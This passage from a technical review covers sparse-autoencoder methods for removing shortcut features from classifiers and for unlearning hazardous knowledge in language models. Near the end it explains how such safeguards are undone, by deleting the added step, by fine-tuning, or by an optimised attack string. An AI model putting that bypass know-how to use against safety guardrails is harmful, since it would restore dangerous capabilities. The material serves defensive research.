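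| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, regression | Correlation with real effect, gradient | Correlation with real effect, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient nearly always gave the right direction, but on the Gemma models it predicted the size of the effect only moderately well. The regression's sign scores look worse than guessing partly because it predicts no change when a latent is inactive at the last token, which the researchers count as an error. Averaging over all tokens mostly fixed this problem. Even then, the regression and the gradient estimate had opposite signs in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model.

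In an example chosen by Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first by an importance score based on unedited activations raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

They also compared rules for choosing up to ten latents to ablate together, across 28 combinations of model and task. On new prompts, the sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's log-probability more than those chosen by correlation in all 28 cases, and more than those chosen by difference in average activation in 24. The researchers designed this comparison after seeing their overall results, and it favours the gradient rule, which selects for large effects on the same output. The study supports using gradients to predict how strongly ablation will affect a model's output.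 It doesn't show which score best isolates an unwanted feature, because none of the tasks involved a shortcut.

The first-order estimate becomes less reliable for larger edits. When Guo and colleagues added or subtracted a latent's direction at its maximum observed strength, the estimate was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the latents chosen by the importance score. That share rose to between 65% and 74% at five times the strength. Developers who plan to push a latent to an extreme value should measure the effect directly.

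### Whether the same units matter across examples

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied whether the units that matter for a task recur across examples and are specific to that task. They tested five language models with up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples per task.

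They repeated this with single neurons and with larger units, namely whole blocks of neurons and attention heads, which move information between tokens.

| | Large units | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's selected units that belong to the circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

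The large units recur across examples, but every task depends on them, so ablating them is a poor way to remove one feature. Neurons are much more specific, but different ones matter for different examples. Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder latents only in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples. If the same is true of shortcuts, the latents that reveal gender in one biography may differ from those in the next, so developers should score latents on many varied examples.

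The table shows results for one attribution method. A second method gave the same pattern but selected different units. The two methods' scores for the large units had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Of the large units that either method put in a task's circuit, 23% were in both circuits, compared with 16% for neurons. A ranking from a single method is therefore better treated as a list of candidates to test.

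Ablating almost anything can reduce accuracy, so Li and Subramani also ablated random sets with the same number and types of units. On the logic task, ablating the circuits reduced accuracy little more than ablating the random sets, even though the large units recurred consistently. A developer can use the same control to check whether the chosen latents matter more than others.

### How many units to suppress

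If a developer suppresses too few latents, the classifier can still use the unwanted feature through the remaining ones. Suppose ten latents each add 0.3 to the classifier's score when a biography describes a woman. Setting four of them to zero lowers the total from 3.0 to 1.8, which may still be enough to decide the prediction. Suppressing too many also removes lower-ranked latents that carry wanted features.

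The right number of features to suppress depends on the model and the units. Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance at matching verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. For the biographies, they kept every latent whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold, which produced 67 candidates. Karvonen and colleagues raised the number of suppressed features until different autoencoders got clearly different scores. This helps to compare autoencoders but doesn't determine how many features a developer should suppress, and they call the best choice an open problem.

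Adding up the scores of single latents doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing them together. Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten latents while Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about Italy's most widely spoken language. The summed scores predicted that "Italian" would become more likely in both cases, but its probability fell from 0.622 to 0.562 with one set and to 0.593 with the other.

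Testing whole sets is therefore safer. With labelled validation data, a developer can remove latents in ranked order and stop when worst-group accuracy no longer improves. Without such data, the developer can remove every candidate they judge irrelevant to the task.

### Human and automated judgement

Marks and colleagues call their version of this procedure Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT). For each of the 67 candidate latents, they looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

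To check these judgements, the researchers used gender labels to pick the 55 candidates with the largest effect on predicting gender. Ablating either set gave the same average accuracy on profession, but worst-group accuracy was 76.0% with human judgement and 62.9% with the labels. Human judgement can therefore work at least as well as labels. However, the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data, so this doesn't test whether a person would recognise an unexpected shortcut. The procedure also requires interpretable units. The researchers gave up on applying it to neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

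Karvonen and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as their filter. They gave it five texts that strongly activated a latent and the five words the latent promoted most, and it rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. They counted a latent as related to a concept if it scored at least 1, because the model often gave 0 to related latents. When the aim is to remove everything unrelated to profession, wrongly scoring a latent 0 removes a useful one.

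They labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where the model disagreed with them. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, and the researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable.

With a kappa of 0.44, the model can still make many errors on the latents that matter. Suppose the human and the model each call 20 out of 100 latents gender-related. They would agree on 68 latents by chance, so a kappa of 0.44 means they agree on about 82. But the model would still miss nine of the 20 latents that the human calls gender-related.

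These errors had a limited effect on the comparison of autoencoders. Spurious correlation removal scores computed with and without the language model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. The filter may matter more to a developer correcting a single classifier, because each wrong judgement leaves part of the shortcut in place or removes something useful.

### Features that are both unwanted and useful

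Some latents both help with the task and carry the unwanted feature. For example, a latent that responds to maternity wards is evidence that someone is a nurse, but in many datasets it also suggests that the person is a woman. Ranking latents by gender labels would tend to remove it, while a filter that protects everything related to profession would keep it.

With data in which gender and profession vary separately, the developer can train a probe for each and compare the latent's two attributions. If ablation narrows the gap in the gender probe's scores by 2.0 and the gap in the profession probe's by 0.1, removing the latent has little effect on profession predictions. If the figures are 1.0 and 0.9, a wider autoencoder might split the latent into more specific ones. If it doesn't, the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

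This decision also depends on where the model will be used. The coloured patches in the skin lesion archive came from a study of children, so a latent for children's skin might help a classifier recognise those images. But melanoma is rare in children, so the latent is also legitimate evidence that a lesion is benign. It may be worth keeping in a clinic that treats all ages, but it is of little use in one that treats only adults.

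## Switching off chosen features in a trained model

Once a developer has a list of latents to suppress, the model needs no further training. A short added step edits the activations of one or more layers whenever the model runs, without changing the weights. Setting the chosen latents to zero can be enough to remove a shortcut from a classifier. Stopping a language model from using a whole body of knowledge takes more extreme edits, which cause more side effects.

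### The editing procedure

For each input, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and take its activations $a$.
2. Encode $a$ into latent activations $z$, decode them into the reconstruction $\hat a$, and store the error $a - \hat a$.
3. Replace the activation $z_j$ of each chosen latent with a new value $z'_j$.
4. Decode the edited list and add the stored error.
5. Pass the result to the next layer and continue as usual.

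If $S$ is the set of chosen latents and $d_j$ the direction of latent $j$, the next layer receives

$$a' = W_d z' + b_d + (a - \hat a) = a + \sum_{j \in S} (z'_j - z_j)\, d_j .$$

The second form shows that adding the error back cancels everything except the edit. If the new value is zero and none of the chosen latents is active, the activations pass through unchanged. Without adding the error back, the activations change a little on every input, including inputs unrelated to the unwanted feature.

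The error can contain both wanted and unwanted information. Suppose the toy layer from earlier, with water along (0.6, 0.8) and webbed feet along (0, 1), also has a third unit for plumage, for which the SAE has no latent. A photograph with water and webbed feet at strength 1 and plumage at 0.5 produces the activations (0.6, 1.8, 0.5). If the SAE gives webbed feet the correct strength but water only 0.8, its reconstruction is (0.48, 1.64, 0) and the error is (0.12, 0.16, 0.5).

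Setting the water latent to zero and discarding the error leaves (0, 1, 0), which contains no water but also no plumage. Adding the error back gives (0.12, 1.16, 0.5), which restores the plumage and a fifth of the water.

An SAE's reconstruction error can matter more than its share of the variance suggests. At one layer of Pythia-70M, the SAE of Marks and colleagues captured 96% of the variance, yet replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 0.55. Discarding the errors throughout the residual stream severely disrupted the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects. But the errors couldn't support this ability alone, since ablating a few latents eliminated it even with every error left in place.

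A developer can edit several layers in the same run. Each later SAE then encodes activations that the earlier edits have already changed.

### Zero, mean, scaled and negative settings

The developer still has to choose the new value $z'_j$. In this example, a water latent has an activation of 4 on photographs with water and 0 on photographs without it. The dataset contains equal numbers of both, so its average activation is 2.

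| Setting | Photograph with water | Photograph without water |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Scaled to a quarter | 1 | 0 |
| Clamped to −4 when active | −4 | 0 |
| Clamped to −4 always | −4 | −4 |

Setting the latent to zero or to its mean, or clamping it permanently, gives both photographs the same value, so the latent no longer carries information about the background. Scaling leaves a weaker signal. Clamping the latent only when it is active reverses the signal, so water counts as evidence against "waterbird", and a classifier retrained on these activations could learn to use the signal again.

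Setting a latent to zero or to its mean removes its information, but the two can lead to different predictions. Suppose a classifier predicts "waterbird" when its score is positive. It adds 0.5 to the score for each unit of the latent, which averages 2, and has a constant of −1 to offset that average contribution. If the bird in a waterbird image contributes 0.6, setting the latent to its mean gives a score of 0.6 + 1 − 1 = 0.6 and the correct prediction. Setting it to zero gives 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the wrong prediction, because the constant still offsets the removed contribution. Retraining the classifier's last layer would correct this.

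The mean is also problematic because it depends on the dataset. Only about a quarter of the Waterbirds training images show water, so the same latent would average about 1 there.

Scaling lets the developer choose how much of the feature to leave. It also keeps activations in proportion, which a soft threshold does not. Multiplying activations of 4 and 0.5 by a quarter gives 1 and 0.125, while a soft threshold with a cut-off of 1 gives 3 and 0.

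Suppressing a feature too strongly can reduce accuracy for groups that rely on it. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) edits a weight instead of latents, and compares edit strengths on Waterbirds and two other datasets. Beyond a certain strength, worst-group accuracy fell because a different group, which still relied on the removed feature, had become the worst one. The paper recommends a binary search for the best strength, treating a change of worst group or a large drop in average accuracy as a sign that the edit is too strong.

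Developers can also write a graded suppression into the weights. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, multiplies each weight $w_{ij}$ of the final layer, which connects unit $j$ to class $i$, by

$$\max(0,\; 1 - \alpha |c_j|),$$

where $c_j$ is entry $j$ of the latent's direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. In the two-unit toy layer, suppressing water at $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the weights of the two units by 0.4 and 0.2. Webbed feet use only the second unit, so their influence also falls to a fifth. Editing the latent itself would have left them intact. The weight edit is therefore less precise when features share units, but it leaves no extra step to run.

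Flovik tested this on image classifiers, including a ResNet-18 trained on ten kinds of object. Suppressing the main latent for churches reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero, with little effect on the other classes. As the suppression strength increased, accuracy stayed stable and then dropped sharply. The strength at which it dropped varied between classes, so a strength that suppresses one feature may barely affect another.

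Flovik also suppressed a latent for towers, which was active on churches and on tall, old petrol pumps. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, probably because the classifier can also recognise a church by its windows or steeple. Accuracy for chain saws rose slightly, which suggests the classifier had used towers as evidence against a chain saw.

### SHIFT: removing gender from a biography classifier

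Much of the later work on removing shortcuts with SAEs builds on SHIFT, the 2024 experiment by Marks and colleagues. They corrected the linear classifier trained on male professors and female nurses. The classifier uses the output of Pythia-70M's second-to-last layer, averaged over all the tokens of a biography.

The researchers inspected 67 candidate latents and zeroed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Many detected gendered pronouns or names. The researchers zeroed one that promoted words such as "husband" and "née", but kept another that was active on "RN" (registered nurse) and "nurse". As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

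They tested every version on the balanced set. An ideal classifier would score 100% on profession and 50% on gender, since its answers would match the person's gender only by chance.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
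| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is an alternative that restricts the classifier's inputs. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to those of each keyword. They then trained a new classifier on these 20 similarities alone. This removed much of the gender signal, but keywords such as "nurse" may carry some of it.

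SHIFT did better on all three measures without any gender labels. For SHIFT, Marks and colleagues used the balanced set only to measure performance. They tuned the training settings for the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data, but not for SHIFT, which makes the comparison fairer.

Retraining raised worst-group accuracy by another 13 points, even though gender still predicts the label perfectly in the training data. The ablation stayed in place during retraining, and the researchers adjusted only the linear classifier, whose input is the edited activations. If those activations had still contained a strong gender signal, the classifier could have learned to use it again, but its agreement with gender fell from 54.0% to 52.0%. Part of the gain may come from correcting the classifier's constant, as in the earlier example.

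For the two rows labeled as using gender labels, the researchers chose units by directly measuring each one's effect on gender predictions, then applied the same kind of ablation. They set the latents to zero and the neurons to their averages. A latent is zero on most inputs, so zero usually means that its feature is absent, but a neuron may have no such neutral value. Even with the labels, the classifier still matched gender in 73.2% of cases after the neurons were ablated. This supports editing latents rather than neurons, although 55 neurons may be too few to carry the same amount of information as the latents.

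The last row is a reference point for the best achievable result. Its classifier was trained on balanced biographies, so gender didn't help it. SHIFT with retraining matched it on average and came within three points on the worst group.

These results come from one small model, and single words often reveal the shortcut it uses. Human inspection also depends on how readable the latents are, so a person would have less information to work with on a task whose important latents are harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. The important latents for the biographies averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for randomly chosen latents and 36.0 for the important neurons.

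### Muting latents in image classifiers

In 2026, Ahsan and colleagues applied a similar edit to an image classifier, using labels instead of human inspection. They trained an SAE on the classifier's second-to-last layer, ranked the latents by their correlation with the shortcut, and set the top 1% to zero, leaving the last layer unchanged.

They compared this with two methods that retrain on labelled groups. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, and subsampling groups (SUBG) trains on equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 25 and 200 labelled images per group, averaged over three runs.

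| Dataset and model | Uncorrected | Muting, 25 / 200 | DFR, 25 / 200 | SUBG, 25 / 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |

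Muting had its largest effect on skin lesions with ResNet50, where worst-group accuracy more than doubled with 25 labels per group. Accuracy averaged over groups also rose, from 71.6% to 83.0%. More labels made no difference, so 25 per group were enough to find the relevant latents. Retraining this classifier with 25 labels per group made it worse.

Muting does much worse on AlexNet, an older and simpler image classifier. On Waterbirds, both retraining methods beat muting at every number of labels, and SUBG led by almost 22 points with 200. On ISIC, muting was ahead with 25 or 50 labels per group but behind with 100 or 200. More labels help a retrained classifier learn better weights, but with muting they can only improve the ranking of the latents. A better ranking can't separate the background from the bird if the SAE mixes them.

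Small differences in the table mean little because the test set has only 100 images per group. At 75% accuracy, the standard error from sampling 100 images is about 4 percentage points. The ISIC gain with ResNet50 is far larger than this, but on Waterbirds, where muting and DFR tie, either method could actually be better.

The method also works when labels cover only one class. Using 25 benign images with a coloured patch and 25 without, muting raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy on ISIC to 74.3%. Labelling only benign images is practical for medical data, where malignant images with a patch are rare. It may also make the ranking more accurate, because every labelled image has the same diagnosis, so a latent can't correlate with the patch merely by detecting cancer.

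Unlike the procedure described above, this one passes only the edited reconstruction to the classifier and discards the error. Some of the improvement might therefore come from discarding the error. Running the classifier on the unedited reconstruction would show how much.

### Whether a long plateau shows clean separation

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of latents they muted. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had muted more than 70% of the latents. They interpret this plateau as a sign that the SAE separates shortcut features from useful ones. They also argue that developers don't need validation data to find the right share to mute.

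Another explanation is that few latents affect the classifier. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 10 represent the background, 40 represent the bird and 950 have almost no influence. Muting the 10 background latents produces the initial gain. The developer can then mute hundreds of the 950 without changing the result, so the length of the plateau mostly reflects how many latents have almost no influence.

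Idle latents can't explain the whole plateau, because muting 70% of the SAE must also leave enough information about the bird. If the 40 bird latents were scattered randomly among the idle ones, muting 70% would remove about 28 of them. Either the remaining 12 are enough, or the bird latents rank near the bottom. Only the second explanation supports the claim of clean separation.

Results from other SAEs suggest that many latents may be idle. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. They raised each latent to a very high value and measured how much CLIP's predictions changed. Of 12,000 latents from one late layer, only 1,322 (11%) passed their threshold for a clear effect. Some of the others may work only in combination, so this figure may understate how many matter.

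In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, only 22% to 45% of the residual stream latents were active even once in a batch of 512 tokens, so setting the rest to zero would have changed nothing on that batch.

Muting random latents would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report this control. If accuracy also stayed level after muting a random 70% of latents, the plateau would not be evidence of separation. The AlexNet results are another reason for caution. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was about 50%, which suggests that muting either missed part of the shortcut or removed useful features.

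The choice of layer may matter as well. Joseph and colleagues also suppressed latents to improve classification on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, and found that middle layers worked best. Ahsan and colleagues edited only the second-to-last layer.

### Always-on clamping in language models

Developers may want to suppress an entire body of knowledge in a language model. Researchers call this unlearning and often test it with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, whose multiple-choice questions stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A successful method lowers accuracy on these questions to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. It should also preserve accuracy on unrelated subjects, which researchers measure with MMLU, a general knowledge test.

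In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) edited two small Gemma models. They chose latents that were often active on text about the unwanted subject and rarely on other text. They clamped each chosen latent to a fixed negative value whenever it was active on a token.

In a case study, researchers varied the value of a single biology latent while the model answered one question. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%, and this changed little down to −5. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to a wrong answer, which reached 99% at about −20. The latent's highest natural activation on the benchmark was 10.9, so the edit had to push the latent about twice that far in the negative direction.

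Zeroing worked for the biographies but not here, perhaps because the knowledge is spread over many latents and layers. If so, zeroing one latent leaves the others intact, while clamping it to a large negative value can outweigh them. A wrong answer after clamping is weak evidence that the model has lost the knowledge, since other latents may still carry it.

Farrell and colleagues tested whether the latents' directions mattered or whether any large disturbance would have the same effect. They kept the original latents as triggers but clamped randomly chosen latents instead. This made unlearning much less effective in Gemma-2-2B. In the older Gemma-2B, it worked as well as the original edit, so the method may have worked there just by disrupting the model whenever the subject came up.

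The main comparison was with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to disrupt its activations on the unwanted subject and preserve them elsewhere. Both methods could reach similar scores on the hazardous questions. Clamping did more damage than RMU to answers on unrelated subjects, but less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Clamping to a fixed value had fewer side effects than multiplying each activation by a negative number, especially when applied to several latents.

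### Conditions on a token or on the whole input

Side effects occur because a latent for the unwanted subject is sometimes active on harmless text. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these side effects in Gemma-2-2B by raising the activation threshold for intervening. Their first version, Clamp Prime, clamps a latent only if its activation exceeds a small positive threshold. If any chosen latent exceeds the threshold, their second version, Refusal Clamp, instead sets one other latent, associated with refusing requests, to a large negative value.

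They combined forgetting and retention in one score. For each test, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps,

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - 0.25}{\text{accuracy before} - 0.25},$$

with limits that keep it between about 0 and 1. The combined score is $R_{\text{general}} \times (1 - R_{\text{hazardous}})$. RMU, for example, lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.6% to 31.5%, so it kept 0.065/0.336, or 19%, of the above-chance accuracy. It lost nothing on general questions, so its combined score is 0.81.

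| Method | Hazardous questions | General questions | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% | 0 |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% | 0.81 |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% | 0.80 |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% | 0.82 |

Refusal Clamp has the highest combined score but the lowest accuracy on general questions. A developer who cares more about retained ability would prefer RMU. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison probably favours clamping slightly, because they used harmless biology texts to choose their latents, while RMU used general encyclopaedia articles to learn what to preserve.

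An attempt to recover an answer by adding an optimised string of characters to a question produced gibberish with both RMU and Refusal Clamp. The test used only one question, but it suggests that both methods disrupt the model instead of making it decline to answer.

A trigger on single tokens has a basic weakness: the longer a harmless text is, the more likely it is to set off the trigger somewhere. Suppose the chosen latents are active by mistake on 2% of harmless tokens, independently of each other. In a text of 100 tokens, the probability of at least one false alarm is

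$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\% .$$

One clamped token can affect all the tokens after it, because later tokens draw on information from earlier ones. If the rule instead requires more than 10% of the tokens to be active, the probability of a false alarm falls below one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that tokens are independent, but a text that mentions a disease once will often mention it again, so the actual advantage is smaller.

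*SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues, 2025) introduces dynamic guardrails, a method that applies a condition of this kind as a hard threshold on whole inputs. The method calculates the share $\rho$ of an input's tokens on which at least one chosen latent is active. The cut-off is usually the 95th percentile of $\rho$ on harmless text, so about 5% of that text exceeds it. Above the cut-off, the method sets all the chosen latents to a large negative value on every token, whether or not they were active. Below it, the model runs unedited.

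To compare methods on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers kept only the questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the four answer options. The original model therefore scores 100%, and these figures aren't comparable with those of Khoriaty and colleagues. For each method, they report the setting that caused the most forgetting while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

| Method | Hazardous questions | General questions |
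|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 100% | 100% |
| Always-on clamping | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Dynamic guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

All three methods retain about the same ability because of how the researchers chose the settings, so the important difference is in the first column. A stronger clamp could make the model forget more under always-on clamping, but retained ability would then fall below the 99% limit. Dynamic guardrails could use strong clamps because most harmless inputs never triggered them.

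Muhamed and colleagues isolated the effect of the condition by running their own latents with and without it. At clamp values beyond −100, both versions unlearned effectively, but only the conditional one kept MMLU accuracy above 99%. Even without the condition, their way of choosing latents lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 8% on average compared with the selection rule of Farrell and colleagues.

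The condition is harder to apply when wanted and unwanted texts are similar. One test aimed to remove a model's knowledge of the Harry Potter books but keep its knowledge from a fan encyclopaedia about them. The model's score for knowledge of the books fell from 33.9 to 1.8, while its score on the encyclopaedia rose slightly, from 35.3 to 37.1. Its score for reproducing passages word for word fell less, from 15.8 to 8.7.

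A cut-off based on the share of tokens can also miss a short passage on the unwanted subject in a long, otherwise harmless document, because the passage may not raise the share enough.

In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a small linear detector on the latents' activations and check it repeatedly while the model writes. When the detector fires, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know" instead of clamping any latents, so the latents are used only to recognise the subject.

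This design makes the two kinds of failure easy to bound. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the share of harmless cases that set off the detector, and $\epsilon_f$ the share of unwanted cases that it misses. If $U$ is the largest possible damage to a harmless answer and $L$ the largest possible leak, then

$$\text{average damage} \le \epsilon_r U, \qquad \text{average leak} \le \epsilon_f L .$$

If 5% of harmless inputs trigger false alarms, the model's performance on harmless inputs can fall by at most 5% of the maximum, however drastic the intervention. The bound on leaks assumes that the intervention itself reveals nothing, which is reasonable for a fixed reply but less certain for a clamp. Both bounds apply only to the kinds of text on which the developer measured the error rates.

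Li and colleagues report that accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell well below the level competing methods reached, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. The main competing methods all change the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show whether an SAE is a better detector than an ordinary text classifier placed in front of the model.

### What happens when someone removes the added step

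None of these clamps and detectors removes the knowledge from the model's weights, so anyone with the weights can run the model without the extra code and get the original behaviour back. Khoriaty and colleagues call this trivial and conclude that the method requires closed weights. Farrell and colleagues likewise see it as useful mainly when people can use the model only through an interface the developer controls.

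A customer may still be able to fine-tune the model. Muhamed and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on the hazardous test questions for ten passes. When the guardrails were active only after fine-tuning, accuracy rose gradually as the protection weakened. When they were active during fine-tuning, accuracy fell to the level of guessing and stayed there for about six passes before recovering.

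Changing the weights alone doesn't solve this problem. In the same experiment, the RMU model relearned the material quickly and eventually did better than the fine-tuned original. Adding the guardrails to the RMU model kept its accuracy near 25% throughout, but again only while the guardrails were running.

Flovik writes the edit into the model's weights, so it can't be skipped by deleting a few lines of code. When suppressing one class of image, it matched the effect of editing activations at run time. Flovik tested it only on image classifiers and didn't try to reverse it through fine-tuning.

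Users have little reason to restore a shortcut such as a photograph's background, so keeping the added step in place is mostly a maintenance problem. The developer has to ship the SAE with the classifier and make sure every copy runs both. If someone fine-tunes the classifier's earlier layers, the SAE's directions may no longer match the features, and the developer has to check the edit again.

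## Penalising or removing features during training

The edits in the previous section remove a feature from a model that already depends on it. If a developer suppresses the feature during training instead, the loss pushes the model to solve the task in other ways, and the finished model runs without an added step. The developer can add a term to the loss that penalises use of the feature, or can delete the feature from the activations throughout training.

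The toy layer from earlier stores water along (0.6, 0.8) and webbed feet along (0, 1). If the developer deletes the component of the activations along the water direction, a photograph with webbed feet produces the activations (−0.48, 0.36), whether or not it also shows water. A classifier trained before the deletion reads webbed feet from the second unit, which is now 0.36 instead of 1, so it may miss them. A classifier trained with the deletion in place can learn to recognise webbed feet from the new pattern.

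### Penalising activations in marked parts of an image

Some shortcuts have a known location, such as a text tag in the corner of an X-ray. For these, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, propose the Targeted Activation Penalty (TAP). An annotator supplies a mask $M$ for each training image, with 1 for pixels that belong to the tag and 0 elsewhere. The network still sees the whole image, and training minimises

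$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{penalty}} .$$

Earlier methods use the same masks to penalise input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The first, "right for the right reasons" (RRR), dates from 2017 and uses

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRR}} = \sum_{i,j} \Big( M_{ij} \sum_k \frac{\partial f_k(X)}{\partial X_{ij}} \Big)^2 ,$$

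where $f_k(X)$ is the network's output for class $k$. A 2021 extension, "right for better reasons" (RBR), also takes into account how the model itself would change if the image did.

A network can still rely on the tag when the tag's input gradient is small, for the same reason that a first-order estimate can miss the effect of ablating a latent. Once a unit is saturated, a brighter tag no longer raises its output, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero. But the unit is still active, and deeper layers can use its output to predict the label. This is one likely reason why the tag can re-emerge in deeper layers despite small input gradients.

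Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in VGG-16 classifiers that grade arthritis from knee X-rays. After training with RRR, the top quarter of input gradients covered only 2% of the tag's area. In the deepest layer examined, the top quarter of activations covered the whole tag, compared with 2% of it in a classifier trained on images without tags. In the three earlier layers, both classifiers had strong activations at almost every point of the tag. Strong activations therefore suggest a shortcut only when they occur near the output.

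TAP penalises the activations directly. For each chosen layer $l$, it adds up the activations of all channels at each position, after the ReLU, to form a map $A^l$. With $L$ chosen layers, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAP}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| M^l \odot A^l \big\|_1 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $M^l$ is the mask, shrunk to the layer's size. Before shrinking the mask, the method widens it by one pixel on each side, because filters spread the tag's influence to neighbouring positions. If a layer has summed activations of (5, 2, 1, 0) at four positions and mask values of (1, 0.5, 0, 0), it contributes 5 + 1 = 6 before averaging.

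Like the L1 penalties described earlier, this one can push activations all the way to zero, where a ReLU's slope is also zero. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that minimising every activation in a layer that a pixel can affect is enough to remove that pixel's input gradient there. The gradient can also be zero when the activations aren't minimised, as the saturated unit shows.

The penalty can affect useful features too. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so weights that stop a filter from responding to a tag in the corner may also stop it from responding to similar shapes elsewhere.

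### Results with accurate and inaccurate masks

Zhang and colleagues used 5,232 chest X-rays of children, labelled for pneumonia, and 8,260 knee X-rays with five grades of arthritis. They added strings of letters that revealed the label, then tested the classifiers on images where the strings pointed to the wrong label or a random one. The table shows the test results, averaged over five runs. Pneumonia results are F-scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms and are best at 1. Knee results are the average error in grades.

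| Training | Pneumonia, DenseNet-121 | Pneumonia, ResNet-18 | Pneumonia, VGG-16 | Knees, DenseNet-121 | Knees, ResNet-18 | Knees, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images without tags | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.913 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.490 |
| Tags, no penalty | 0.426 | 0.711 | 0.717 | 1.650 | 1.641 | 1.587 |
| Tags, RRR | 0.429 | 0.891 | 0.928 | 1.233 | 1.224 | 1.167 |
| Tags, RBR | 0.922 | 0.923 | 0.825 | 1.322 | 1.304 | 1.422 |
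| Tags, TAP | 0.945 | 0.923 | 0.922 | 0.623 | 0.607 | 0.587 |

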